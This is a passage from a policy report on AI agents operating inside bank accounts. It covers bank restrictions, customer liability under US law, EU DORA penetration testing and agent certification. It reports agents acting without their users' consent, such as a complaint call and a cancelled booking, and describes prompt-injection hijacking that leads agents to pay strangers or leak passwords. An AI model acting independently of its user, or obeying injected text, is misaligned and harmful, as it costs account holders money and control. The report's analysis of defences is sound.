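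Schwab is also building its own connections for outside agents, using MCP. An agent could use them to look up balances and investment research but not to move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets, because MCP doesn't make a connection read-only by itself.

The table shows where six institutions stood by early December.

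| Institution | Agents acting inside accounts | What it permits or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Read-only access through connectors such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Does not permit them | Read-only access through certain connectors |
| Bank of America | Limits them while it works out who is liable | Wants a human to approve money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks those it detects | Read-only connections, in development |
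| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's risk | Reserves the right to block particular tools |
| PNC | Prohibits their transactions from December | Exceptions that the bank specifically allows |

### What the agents had done

On 22 October, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some agents inside customer accounts had acted independently of their users. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills gave the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. She added that most agents were following their users' instructions, though without the bank's permission, and that agents weren't hacking or draining accounts.

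Morgan Stanley, which has blocked outside agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there are no confirmed reports of a customer losing money. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that most of the cases involved customers who had shared their passwords, which might break a bank's rules but was "in no way" a cyberattack.

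These reports are good evidence that banks often don't know who is operating an account, but much weaker evidence that agents often disobey. The agent that made the complaint may have pursued its user's goal in a way nobody had approved, as the Australian assistant did when it cancelled another gym member's booking.

### New terms for customers

Over the following weeks the banks used their contracts to shift the risk to customers. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests from an AI tool as if the customer had made them. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report, adds that customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof of the withdrawal and show it to the bank on request. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where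 the bank can't always see it.

Under JPMorgan Chase's new agreement, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. The agreement took effect on 27 October according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, but National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives the date as 1 January 2027. Citi went further by holding customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. Customers face no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reported on 4 December that Citizens and Ally had issued similar warnings about outside agents.

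### Why a bank can't easily tell an agent from a thief

When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's systems identify it as the customer, much as they would a thief who had stolen the password, and keep no separate record of what the agent did.

Banks look for signs of automation, but their fraud controls assume that a human is behind every session. According to an industry commentary in Digital Transactions (2026), models trained on human behaviour can flag legitimate agents or miss malicious ones. A bank that blocks everything that looks automated shuts out customers' agents along with thieves' software, while a more lenient bank may let both in. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, a bank executive named Ward says he built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted his own bank would notice they weren't him.

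Another speaker, Athinathan, listed four things a bank needs to confirm:

1. The right human is behind the request.
2. The right agent is acting for that human.
3. The agent has permission to act.
4. The customer meant the agent to do what it did.

A security test of the agent helps a little with the last of these, because an agent that resists hijacking is more likely to do what its user meant. It doesn't help with the first three. Even if testers find an agent almost impossible to hijack, the bank still can't tell whether that agent or some other program has just logged in. A thief with a stolen password could also use the well-tested agent, which would then carry out the thief's instructions.

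Testing would be more useful to banks if they could recognise each agent. A bank could then admit only products that had passed a test, and set a limit for each one. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let companies recognise when a personal agent is acting for a customer. But as with Visa's protocol for merchants, a hijacked agent would still identify itself correctly, so the bank would also need to check the agent's requests.

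The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued in November that agents should not yet have access to financial accounts. It called agents' resistance to prompt injection "not nearly good enough" in a post quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The published tests partly support this, but some models were far safer than others in those tests, and the banks' general ban does not distinguish between them.

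### Deposits and the right to choose a tool

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could automatically move households' spare cash to wherever it earned most. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. At those rates, $10,000 earns about $10 a year in an average checking account and at least $330 in one of those online accounts.

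JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites an estimate that paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. This is close to a worst case, because people need to keep some of that money available for bills. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear that AI agents will move these deposits "completely overdone", since customers can already move their money quickly online.

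JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn the customer more. Outside agents could offer nearly the same service, but their developers would have less reason to keep the money at JPMorgan.

The security argument can be sound even if banks also have a commercial motive. Wells Fargo has the same kind of deposits to lose and still chose not to block agents outright. The banks' motives will be easier to judge once they have secure connections for agents. If they then let agents pay bills but not move savings to a competitor, security will be a poor explanation for the restriction.

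Customers can reply that the money and the choice of tool are theirs. American financial firms had this argument in late 2025, when Fidelity and Schwab made some customers change login details that they had shared with services used by their financial advisers. The head of one such service called Fidelity's move an "anticompetitive power grab", according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms*.

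The law gives customers only limited support. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which concerns people's access to their own financial data. The rule required banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. Banking groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing it. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

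The bureau is now rewriting the rule and sent a proposal for White House review in August 2026. It has not yet decided whether banks may charge for access or who counts as a customer's representative. FedScoop's *Senate Democrats urge CFPB to ignore big banks' interest* reports that three Democratic senators argued in 2025 that fees would let big banks stifle competition. Even the 2024 rule covered only data, so it would have helped a customer whose agent reads transactions but not one whose agent makes payments.

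Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would go further by letting users appoint an agent to deal with large online platforms on the same terms as the users themselves. The platforms could not unreasonably block it. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that the draft covers personal finance services with more than 50 million American customers, so it would reach only the largest banks. The draft would also create a federal registry of trusted agents, which must act in their users' interests. Warner released it for comment before formally introducing a bill.

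### When US law makes a bank repay

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose when someone takes money from their account electronically. Regulation E sets out the details. Dayen explains in *The Smallest Regulations Can Make a Big Difference* that a customer who tells the bank within two business days loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and the customer has 60 days to report the transfer.

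These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. For a payment made by an agent, the analysis runs roughly as follows.

1. The Act must cover the payment. It covers most electronic transfers from consumer accounts, but banks have long treated wire transfers as outside it. That may be changing. Dryhurst and Mezzino (2026), in *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims*, discuss a customer who lost $106,000 after a caller posing as bank staff took control of his phone.
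2. Someone other than the customer must have initiated the transfer, without "actual authority" and without any benefit to the customer.
3. The customer must not have given that person the means of access, such as a card or password. If the customer did, the bank need not repay transfers by that person until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The official commentary applies this even when the person does more than the customer allowed.
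4. If a fraudster tricked the customer into handing over the means of access, the transfer still counts as unauthorised. The CFPB confirmed this in guidance in June 2021.

The third step was written with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a bank card and takes out too much. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. With Muse, a bank could argue that the customer bears the loss because they gave the password to Meta, which runs the agent on its own servers. An open-source agent on the customer's laptop may have no company behind it, so a court might treat it as the customer's tool and find that the customer initiated the transfer, which would also leave the customer with the loss.

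The rule therefore does little to help a customer whose agent simply makes a mistake. Suppose someone gives an agent their password and asks it to pay a $90 bill, and it pays $900. The agent exceeded its authority, but the customer had given it access, so the bank can probably refuse to repay. The customer can ask the company that received the payment to return the extra $810.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. If a stranger's web page makes the agent send the stranger $900, the bank can still argue that the customer's agent initiated the payment. The customer can reply that the stranger initiated it, using the agent like a hacked computer, and that nobody gave the stranger access. The 2021 guidance helps the customer only indirectly, because it concerns a person who is tricked into sharing a password, whereas this customer willingly shared the password with a genuine agent that the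 stranger then tricked.

The customer's case is stronger if the hijacked agent leaks the password and the thief then logs in and transfers the money, because the thief plainly initiated the transfer and received nothing from the customer. Someone who gives a password to a fake agent built by criminals to collect logins also has a good case, because the guidance describes almost exactly that situation.

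A confirmation prompt could weaken the customer's claim. If a hijacked agent shows a plausible payment and the customer approves it, the bank can say the customer made the payment. The prompt would still prevent many thefts, but the customer would probably bear the loss from those it missed. Britain treats some deceived customers more generously. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* reports that British banks must repay victims of certain scams up to £85,000, even though the victims made the payments themselves, and that the sending and receiving banks split the cost.

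No American court appears to have decided how these rules apply to a hijacked agent. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect such cases to test the limits of consumer protection law.

### Whether the banks' new terms hold

Some press reports make the customer's position sound worse than it is. NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents As Bots Access Customer Accounts* says that transactions "cannot be deemed unauthorized" if the customer shared their login. Gulf News, citing the same source, says only that such transactions can't automatically be called unauthorised. That is closer to the law, because the Act still protects a customer who was deceived into sharing a login.

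A bank can't remove rights under the Act by contract, although The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) claims that banks with the new terms "can't be held accountable" for losses caused by rogue agents. The Act forbids agreements that waive those rights, and the CFPB has said that a bank can't rely on a term that withdraws protection because the customer shared account details with a third party.

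The new terms have less effect where they go beyond Regulation E. Wells Fargo may hold customers responsible until they tell the bank that an agent's permission has ended, because the regulation already says much the same. Wells Fargo's demand for proof is more doubtful, since the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Citi's term on hacked tools is the most open to challenge, at least where a thief uses a leaked password.

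In practice, a customer still has to persuade the bank, and the money may already be gone. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* allows bill payments of up to $50,000 that reach the recipient within seconds and can't be canceled. Customers may not get much help from the regulator either. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) says the CFPB's future has "rarely been more uncertain" and mentions an official report on the effects of the agency's cutbacks.

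### Robinhood's separate account

Robinhood also leaves the risk with the customer, but its separate account for agents limits trading losses to roughly the amount deposited. The customer can shut the agent off at any time.

Unlike someone who shares a bank password, a Robinhood customer knows beforehand how much they could lose. If they put $500 in the account, they can lose about as much as a bank customer who reports a theft late under Regulation E. To get that limit, the bank customer has to show that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies. The Robinhood customer keeps the rest of their savings without a dispute, but has no obvious way to recover the $500.

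The shut-off protects customers less reliably than the separate funds, because it works only after the customer notices something is wrong. An agent can place several bad trades in a minute. In the DecodingTrust tests, one agent placed six before refusing to continue.

Banks could offer a similar account for bills and shopping. Ward notes that companies' treasury systems already give software limited authority to move money, and they log what it does. He expects consumer agents to need the same, with limits set by the bank. The bank would know which activity came from the agent, because only the agent would use that connection.

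### Could liability rules replace testing?

Most people trust credit cards without reading a security report, largely because US law limits their liability for unauthorised use to $50 and many issuers charge nothing. Issuers pay for most fraud, so they have good reason to prevent it. If agent makers or banks had to repay customers in the same way, they would have a similar incentive to test agents, and customers would not need to understand the results. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a related argument in September when he told Congress that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI companies liable for what they build.

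A serious objection to relying on outside tests is that a guarantee of repayment protects a customer against theft better than a favourable test report, which can't rule out a new attack. Liability rules can also be written to cover ordinary mistakes, while a red team mainly looks for attacks.

The banks' terms put the loss on customers, who can do least to make an agent safer. Meta offers some cover for purchases made through Muse, up to $1,000 per claim. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, this includes damage, loss and price drops, which makes it more like a shopping guarantee than insurance against an emptied bank account. When a senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should pay for a rogue agent's transfer, she declined to take a position.

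Even a good liability rule would depend on testing. Suppose an insurer promised to repay $1,000 for every hijack, and each customer's agent read ten hostile texts a year. The expected annual cost per customer would be $50 at the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's Arena (0.5%) and $850 at the highest (8.5%). An insurer that didn't know which rate applied couldn't set a sensible price. The card industry uses both liability rules and testing. Its security standard requires many companies that handle card data to have testers attack their systems regularly.

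To apply a liability rule, someone also has to establish what happened. The agent's maker could blame the website, the bank could blame the customer for sharing a password, and the customer might know only that the money was gone. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) compares this with Zelle, the American instant payment service, where scams led to years of disputes about who was responsible. The records testers need, such as what the agent read before it paid, would also show who caused the loss, although testing itself can't settle a particular dispute.

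Repayment can also only make up for lost money. When an agent has read-only access, which most of these banks still allow, the main danger is a data leak. A cap on losses would do little about that, so customers depend much more on whether someone has tested what else the agent can do with their data.

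## Europe's compulsory attack tests for banks, and proposals to test agents

Perplexity, Anthropic and Meta could choose how much outside testing to invite, but large European banks must undergo a realistic attack on their working systems at least once every three years. This requirement comes from the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

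The Act calls this threat-led penetration testing. In an ordinary penetration test, testers look for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. In a threat-led test, they imitate particular criminals or hostile states that could plausibly attack the bank, and they target its staff and procedures as well as its computers.

### Which firms, and how often

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The test is compulsory for banks whose failure could threaten the financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest insurers and stock exchanges, among others. Supervisors can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test, add other firms, and change how often a firm is tested.

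All but the smallest financial firms must also test the systems behind their critical or important functions every year. These tests can be much simpler, and the testers can be employees if they are independent of the people whose work they check.

### How a test runs

1. **Preparation.** The supervisor notifies the bank, which has six months to submit a document setting out what the testers will attack. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the bank's systems.
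2. **Threat intelligence.** An outside firm spends about four weeks finding out what a real attacker could learn, such as leaked passwords or details that employees have posted online. It proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. One of them may be a fictional threat that anticipates future attacks.
3. **Attack.** For at least 12 weeks, the testers try to reach agreed targets in the bank's live systems. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test the later stages of the attack.
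4. **Review.** The control team tells the defenders about the test. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides have written reports and replayed the attack together.
5. **Repair.** Once the supervisor has checked the reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a repair plan. For each flaw, the plan gives the underlying cause, the proposed remedy, the expected completion date and the people responsible.

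Leg-ups would be useful in testing agents. Testers could start with a model they had already hijacked, then check whether the controls around it still prevented a payment. They would learn how much damage a successful prompt injection could do without first spending weeks looking for one.

The bank must also explain the cause of each flaw, even if the cause lies in the design of the whole system. OpenAI's bounty, by contrast, favours flaws that the company can fix in discrete steps.

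### Who may attack, and who sees the results

An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in such testing and at least two more testers with two years each. It also needs references from five earlier assignments and insurance against its own mistakes. Some firms may use their own employees if the supervisor agrees, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. With one test every three years, outsiders might attack such a firm only once in nine years. The most significant banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders.

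The bank hires the testers, as Perplexity did for its audit of Comet, but a public authority takes part in every stage of the bank's test. The authority approves the scope and the attack plan, and can reject testers who don't meet the requirements.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. It includes the dates, the functions tested and the length of the attack, but it doesn't have to mention any flaws, so customers can't treat it as proof of good security. The EU based its rules on an older framework called TIBER-EU, and DNB and Bundesbank's *TIBER Short Read* states that there is "no such thing as 'passing' or 'failing' a TIBER test".

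Customers are unlikely to see the attestation. It exists mainly so that authorities in other countries can accept the test, and the rules don't require the bank to publish the attestation or the findings. Testers need permission to disclose results. This secrecy protects banks while they fix flaws, but it also prevents customers from comparing banks.

Britain publishes a little more about its scheme, CBEST. Before 2023, only participating firms received the results, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* combines the findings of 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per assessment. These figures don't show what share of attempts succeeded.

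Many of the weaknesses the testers found were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, login details saved in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to check who was contacting them. The helpdesk problem resembles the flaw in Meta's Instagram assistant. Compulsory testing evidently hasn't rid large financial firms of such mistakes, though they might make more without it. The Bank of England also warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, as Perplexity's first repairs to Comet did.

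### Whether a consumer agent falls under these rules

DORA's duty to undergo threat-led tests applies to financial firms. The Act lists 20 kinds, including banks, payment companies, crypto firms and account information services, which collect data from customers' accounts at other firms. Technology companies that make general-purpose agents aren't on the list.

The maker of an agent could become a financial firm under the Act by getting a licence to collect bank data itself. It would then have to test its important systems every year, unless it was very small, but would face a threat-led test only if a supervisor selected it. If it relied on a licensed data aggregator instead, the duties would probably fall on the aggregator, and the maker would be the aggregator's customer, not its supplier.

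Suppliers to financial firms can also come under DORA. When a bank builds an assistant on another company's model, as Bunq did with Claude, the bank may have to include that company in its threat-led test. This depends on whether the assistant supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Making payments would normally qualify, but answering questions about spending might not. The argument for including an assistant is stronger if it handles nearly all of a bank's customer support, as Finn does.

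European authorities can also designate a technology company as a critical supplier if many financial firms depend on it and can't easily replace it. They can then inspect the company, examine how it tests its systems and recommend changes. But they focus on the services it sells to financial firms, so they could still overlook its consumer agent.

The gap is therefore widest when customers bring their own agents. Testers might spend 12 weeks attacking a model inside a bank's payment service, while DORA might not require any test of the same model when a customer uses it to log in to that bank. The bank's testers could imitate a hijacked customer agent in one of their scenarios. That would show whether the bank notices suspicious payments, but not how easily a stranger could hijack the agent.

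### What is proposed or in force for agents

One proposal is for financial regulators to scrutinise agents before they reach the market. Human brokers in the United States must pass exams and follow rules that protect their clients. An agent's maker might avoid those rules by arguing that it only sells software and that the user makes the trades. The CFPB can already act against unfair or deceptive practices in consumer banking, so it could warn makers to expect scrutiny before launch. But this authority doesn't let it license products, and it might need new legislation to block a release. Regulators would also have to consider risks other than hijacking. If a quarter of a bank's depositors used agents built on the same model, one piece of bad news could make them all withdraw money at once. A security test wouldn't detect this, because each agent would be doing what its user wanted.

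The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, is working on voluntary standards. In January 2026 CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, and in February NIST announced an initiative on agent standards. CAISI can draw on the attacks from Gray Swan's Arena when it builds its own tests. Companies can ignore NIST's guidance, but banks could require them to follow it before giving them access to their systems.

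Private certification is further along. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for them. To keep its certificate, a company must have its agent attacked in tests at least every three months. The link to insurance could make the tests more rigorous, since an insurer loses money if it covers an agent that is easy to hijack. This incentive is weaker for consumer agents unless the policy also repays customers for money they lose.

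State laws in the US mostly address other risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of one customer's savings falls far below that threshold. Developers must disclose how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. A California privacy rule requires yearly cybersecurity audits of many businesses that handle a lot of personal data, with the first reports due in 2028. These audits examine how the whole company protects personal data and need not include an attempt to hijack its AI agent.

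| Scheme | Who tests | Who pays | What the public sees | Can failure stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA's threat-led tests | Outsiders, or approved employees at some firms | The financial firm | Nothing is compulsory | Not automatically, but the firm must plan repairs |
| Scrutiny by financial regulators | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly, with new powers |
| NIST and CAISI | CAISI, or companies that follow the guidance | Taxpayers for CAISI's tests, companies for their own | Guidance and some findings | No |
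| AIUC-1 | Independent auditors and testers | The company seeking the certificate | That the company holds a certificate | No, but the company can lose its certificate |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | The developer | The developer's safety framework and summaries of its assessments | No |
| California's cybersecurity audits | An independent auditor, who may be an employee | The business | Nothing is compulsory | No |

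### Cost

The main objection to compulsory tests is their cost. Under the EU rules, a threat-led test needs at least three outside testers for 12 weeks and two intelligence specialists for about four. If they all worked full time, that would be 44 weeks of work. At an assumed €8,000 a week, the bank would pay about €350,000, not counting its own staff's time.

Meta could easily afford that, since it paid about $1.2 million in Muse bounties in a few months, but a start-up might not be able to. The EU limits the burden by selecting mostly large firms, but a firm's size is a poor guide to the risk for an individual user, because a small company's agent can empty an account just as Meta's can.

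Regulators could instead base the test on what the agent can do. If it can spend only $50 from a separate account, testers mainly need to check that the limit holds and that the agent doesn't leak data. An agent with full access to a bank account would need a much longer attack. Agent makers could also share some of the cost. DORA lets several financial firms test a common supplier together, and companies whose agents use the same model could test it together too. Each would still have to test its own product, since the same model can be much easier to hijack in one harness than in another.

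### Slower releases

After the authority approves the scope of a full threat-led test, the intelligence work, attack, review and repair plan can take about 34 weeks, not counting time for the authority's own checks. OpenAI sent Atlas users a retrained agent about two months after launch. If it had needed to complete such a test first, users would have spent much longer with the older, less resistant version.

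But a compulsory test doesn't have to delay every release. European banks keep operating while testers attack them. An agent's maker could start with few users and no payments, then remove those restrictions after the test. Meta could have done this with Muse. Makers could also release urgent security fixes immediately and have them tested afterwards.

DORA also offers a model for quicker checks before release. It requires central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, and central securities depositories, which record who owns securities, to look for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy software. For agents, a short check before each release could accompany a longer attack test every year or so.

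### Certificates that go out of date

An agent can change many times while its certificate is still valid. A company that retrained its agent every two months would release 18 versions in three years, and a test every three years would cover only one of them. If the company updated the agent every month, even quarterly tests would miss two out of three versions. Banks' systems also change between attack tests, but DORA also requires banks to test and approve those changes.

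Some parts of an agent, such as a spending limit, are easy to retest automatically after every update. The maker can also rerun old attacks on the model to check that an update hasn't reopened a known weakness, but outsiders would still need to design new attacks after any major change.

A company has an incentive to describe its changes as minor. Regulators or certifiers should therefore decide in advance which changes require a new test. These should include a new model, a new tool, wider permissions and fewer confirmation prompts. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have needed a new test before it relaxed its block on financial sites, even if the model had stayed the same.

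The certificate should list the model, harness and permissions that the testers examined, and lapse when any of them changes significantly. It also needs an expiry date, because new flaws can turn up in the software around the model, as they did with Muse. Most customers won't check these details, but a bank that could recognise the agent could check them automatically. If the certificate had lapsed, the bank could limit the agent to read-only access until the maker had it retested.
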